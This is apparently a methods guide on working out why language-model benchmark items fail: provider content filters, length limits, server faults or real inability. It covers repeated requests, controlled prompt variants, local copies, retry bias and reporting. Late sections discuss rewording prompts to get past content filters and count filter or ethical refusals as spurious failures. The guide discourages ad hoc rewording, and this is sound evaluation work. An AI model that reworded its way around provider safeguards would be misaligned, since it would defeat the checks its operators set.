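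NVIDIA's evaluation software sorts failures automatically, but it detects refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". Most of Claude's filter blocks contain no text, so the software would label them as empty replies. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, checks both the reply's text and the provider's "content_filter" signal. For Cybench, it reports the refusal rate separately and leaves the raw score unchanged.

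The filter may also have blocked the grader. When a language model grades the answers, its prompt usually contains the item and the reply, either of which can trigger a filter. DataRobot's *safety_refusal* test marks these cases as inconclusive instead of giving the tested model a zero.

### Repeat the same request

The next step is to resend the failed request, unchanged, at several different times. If a server randomly drops 10% of requests, the chance that it drops the same one five times in a row is 1 in 100,000. But outages can last for hours, so five failures within a minute could all come from the same outage.

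A prompt over the length limit should fail every time. Filter blocks usually repeat too, but OpenAI answered all four of the rejected GPT-6 Luna requests on a second attempt, so one success doesn't rule out a filter.

*Code as a Weapon* (2026) used OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, through a free hosting service, to classify requests for malicious code. The first full pass produced 131 errors. The study counts 123 persistent refusals, which came back as HTTP 403, and 115 of these were on prompts from one collection of harmful requests. Random faults would be unlikely to cluster this way, and the study attributes the refusals to a filter run by the host.

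### Change one feature of the prompt

If a fragmented item keeps failing, the evaluator should send the same item with normal spacing. If the clean version also fails, the fragmentation is not necessary for the failure. If it does not, the cause could be the unusual characters or the extra tokens.

A length-matched prompt can test whether a fragmented prompt fails because of its length. It contains ordinary text on the same subject and has the same number of tokens. If both prompts fail, length is the likely cause. If only the fragmented prompt fails, length alone cannot explain the failure.

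The evaluator can then change the characters but keep the meaning, for example by writing a formal rule as an English sentence. The opposite test keeps the form and changes the meaning, as *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) did with a labeling task in Chinese. ByteDance's model Doubao refused 61 of 72 calls on one group of political items about China, but none of 24 calls on matched items without political content. This shows that the political content triggered the refusals, but it doesn't show whether they came from a filter or from the model.

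Neither kind of change fully isolates the cause of a failure, because new wording may also alter an item's length or difficulty. Testing several versions of each item is therefore better than testing one, especially since a single digit affected how often Claude Fable 5.1's filter blocked a prompt.

Raising the fragmentation rate in steps, on documents of different lengths, helps to distinguish a length limit from a characters-per-token filter. A length limit stops long documents first, while a filter stops most documents at about the same fragmentation rate. If fragmentation only makes the text harder for the model to process, the model will still reply, but with more mistakes.

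The evaluator can also keep the document but ask only for one fixed word in reply. The model can do this without understanding the document, so if the request still fails, a lack of ability is probably not the cause.

### Try other copies and models

If the model's weights are public, the evaluator can run them locally without a content filter. If the local copy answers prompts that the host rejected, something in the hosted service is probably causing the rejections. The evaluator should first compare the two copies on clean items, because their answers can differ even when nothing is blocked.

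A local copy can also show whether the model itself is refusing. *GMP* (2026), a content moderation benchmark, left gpt-oss-20b out of its main analysis because the model gave no usable output on over 90% of items, usually returning an empty reply. The study attributes this to the model's safety training. If so, a correctly configured local copy should return empty replies too.

When the model is closed, the best substitute test is to send the same prompt to another model from the same provider. If that model answers, the prompt is valid and the provider's whole service is not down. But that model may have a different filter or none, so its answer doesn't show what triggered the block.

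A model from another family is a weaker control. One of Desyatirikov's early watermark tests correctly detected no watermark in an unwatermarked Qwen model but falsely detected one in Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic did not list as watermarked at the time.

### What each cause predicts

The table gives the most likely result for each cause when a fragmented item has failed. "Passes" means that the request returns an answer.

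| Test | Character-sensitive filter | Topic-sensitive filter | Length limit | Server fault | Real inability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw response | Block signal, if the provider labels blocks | Block signal, if the provider labels blocks | Length error, or output cut off | Code 500 or above, or a timeout | Complete but wrong answer |
| Identical repeats | Usually fail | Usually fail | Always fail | Often pass later | Often wrong again |
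| Clean version | Passes | Fails | Passes if short enough | No consistent change | Correct |
| Ordinary text of the same length | Passes | Fails if on the same topic | Fails | May time out | Correct, unless length is the difficulty |
| Same meaning, ordinary characters | Passes | Fails | Depends on the new length | No consistent change | Often correct |
| Similar characters, harmless new topic | Fails | Passes | Fails | No consistent change | Often wrong |
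| Local copy | Answers | Answers | Answers if its limit is higher | Answers | Also wrong |
| Rising fragmentation | Blocks start at a similar rate for all documents | No steady rise | Long documents fail first | No steady rise | Accuracy changes, but replies continue |

A failure can have more than one cause. A trained classifier, for example, may react to the combination of characters and topic, so the "same meaning" and "new topic" versions might both pass even though a filter caused the original failure.

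### A test of the DeepSeek failures

These steps can be combined to test why DeepSeek-V3 failed on contracts broken into single letters. DeepSeek-V3.2 would be a good model to use because it is probably the version that Tong and colleagues used, its weights are public, and Google Cloud has offered a hosted copy. Running a local copy would require a server with several large graphics processors.

The test would use excerpts from 100 harmless commercial contracts. Each excerpt has about 6,300 tokens, so a prompt with the original and a copy missing a tenth of its lines has about 12,000. Both the hosted and the local model receive three versions:

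| Version | Text | Approximate prompt length |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | The excerpt with normal spacing | 12,000 tokens |
| Fragmented | The same excerpt with every letter spaced out | 45,000 tokens |
| Length-matched | The clean excerpt plus ordinary text from other contracts | 45,000 tokens |

These lengths leave plenty of room. Even the 64,000-token limit of early 2025 would allow 45,000 tokens, and the correct answer to a fragmented prompt would take only about 2,400. Sending one overlong prompt of ordinary text would show how the host reports a length error.

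The main outcome is whether a request returns an answer, right or wrong. Accuracy is recorded separately, because the length-matched task is harder than the clean one. The program should send all versions in random order so that a temporary outage affects them about equally.

The sample size depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. Suppose that 20% of fragmented prompts fail, compared with 5% of length-matched ones. For a 90% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of contracts is

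n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

n = 10.5 × (0.16 + 0.0475) / 0.0225 ≈ 97

One hundred contracts are therefore enough. If almost all the fragmented prompts fail, as Tong and colleagues reported, far fewer would be enough. If none of the 100 fails, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3%.

Sending each prompt three times, for a total of 1,800 requests, would show whether failures repeat. But three requests with the same contract are not independent tests. If their outcomes have a correlation of 0.8, 300 requests provide about as much information as 115 independent ones (300 / (1 + 2 × 0.8)). For such data, NIST, the US standards agency, recommends mixed models, which separate the variation between items from other variation.

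| Hosted, fragmented | Hosted, length-matched | Local, fragmented | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | Passes | Something in the service reacts to fragmented text, possibly a filter |
| Fails | Fails | Passes | The service has trouble with long prompts |
| Fails | Passes | Fails | The model or its software cannot handle the text |
| Passes | Passes | Passes | The failure depended on the host, the version or longer contracts |

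If the clean prompts also passed, the first row would be strong evidence for the character hypothesis on that host. Testing spaced text on other harmless subjects would then show whether the contracts' content mattered.

### Set the stopping rules in advance

An evaluator who keeps collecting data until a difference looks significant will too often find one that isn't real. Testing after each of five equal batches, and stopping as soon as p falls below 0.05, raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 14%. The evaluator should therefore set the number of items and repeats, the main comparison, and the failure rate at which the run will stop or count as inconclusive before the run begins. Desyatirikov's plan included such a rule for uneven blocking.

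The plan should also limit retries. According to UK AISI's *Handling Errors*, retries can distort results when some kinds of input fail more often, because those inputs get more chances to succeed.

Suppose a model answers correctly half the time, and an output filter blocks 60% of its wrong answers but none of its correct ones. On the first attempt, 50% of items have a correct answer, 20% have a wrong one and 30% are blocked. One retry of the blocked items raises the score to 65%, and unlimited retries raise it to 71%, although the model's ability has not changed.

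LangChain's *Evaluate with retry* shows how to rerun only the failed items after rate limits or network errors. This is reasonable when the failures are unrelated to the items. Timeouts may be related, since hard items often take longer. Evaluators should keep the first result, allow every item the same maximum number of retries, and check whether retried items scored differently from the rest.

### What evaluation tools and guidelines recommend

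Inspect treats a filter block as an ordinary output by default. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, a blocked item typically scores zero, so it looks the same as a real failure. An optional setting records blocks as errors instead, but by default the first error stops the run, so the evaluator must also set Inspect to continue after errors.

This setting can change the reported accuracy. According to UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, Inspect includes wrong and missing answers in the denominator but excludes items that end in an error, unless the evaluator chooses to score them. By default, it therefore counts blocked items, as an all-item score does. If blocks are recorded as errors, it excludes them, as an answered-only score does.

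Inspect can also label a missing answer separately from a wrong one. But when it averages repeated runs of an item, it counts both as zero by default, so an evaluator has to look at the individual runs to tell them apart.

METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI agents, has published example guidelines for estimating what a model could do after moderate improvement. METR (2024) describes them as informed guesses. They classify infrastructure bugs and refusals on ethical grounds as "spurious" failures. An evaluator may fix the problem and rerun the task, patch the problem and continue the run, or count the run as a success. Counting every such run as a success gives an upper bound, which is useful when underestimating a dangerous ability would be harmful but is a poor estimate of what ordinary users get.

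METR currently looks for spurious failures on a small set of practice tasks before its main test of six independent runs per task. For open-weight models, it first looks for a host with "stable, correct inference", according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, published shared guidance titled *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The network asks evaluators to keep full logs, record the host, and state whether safeguards were on and why. It also recommends comparing early results with published scores, because a host may run a model with a faulty template or a shorter context length. It acknowledges that evaluators have no robust way to avoid unintended refusals.

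### Exemptions and rewording

The most direct way to test whether a filter caused a failure is to ask the provider to turn it off, then rerun the same prompts on the same model. If the model then answers the blocked items correctly, the filter was hiding its ability. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends that AI companies give outside evaluators access without safeguards that operate during use, though small research teams may not get it. The score with the filter on is still needed, because it describes the service that ordinary customers use.

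Rewording blocked items until they pass is not a substitute, because the new items may be easier or harder and the model is no longer tested on the same items as the models it is compared with. The evaluator also selects whichever wording the filter happened to allow, and that wording may not work as well again, as Desyatirikov found with the number chosen in the pilot. Repeated attempts to get past a safeguard may also break the provider's rules.

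Under the network's guidance, evaluators may adjust prompts to reduce refusals when they want to measure the upper limit of a model's ability, but they should do this on separate items and document every change. They can then use the revised instructions on the whole test set instead of choosing a wording for each blocked item. For a fair comparison, evaluators should give every model the same revision and report the result as a new version of the benchmark, next to the original score.

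### A reporting checklist

A benchmark report with unanswered items should include:

- the model name returned by the API, the host and the test dates
- the prompt format, output limit, reasoning effort, filter settings and any fallback model
- separate counts of answers, filter blocks, model refusals, transport failures, empty replies and unreadable answers
- the original error codes, stop reasons and policy categories
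- coverage by subject, format and prompt length
- the all-item score, the answered-only score and the highest possible score
- first-attempt results, the retry rule and the number of retries
- failures of the grading model, counted separately
- the analysis plan and any departures from it
- every reworded item, with its original wording and result
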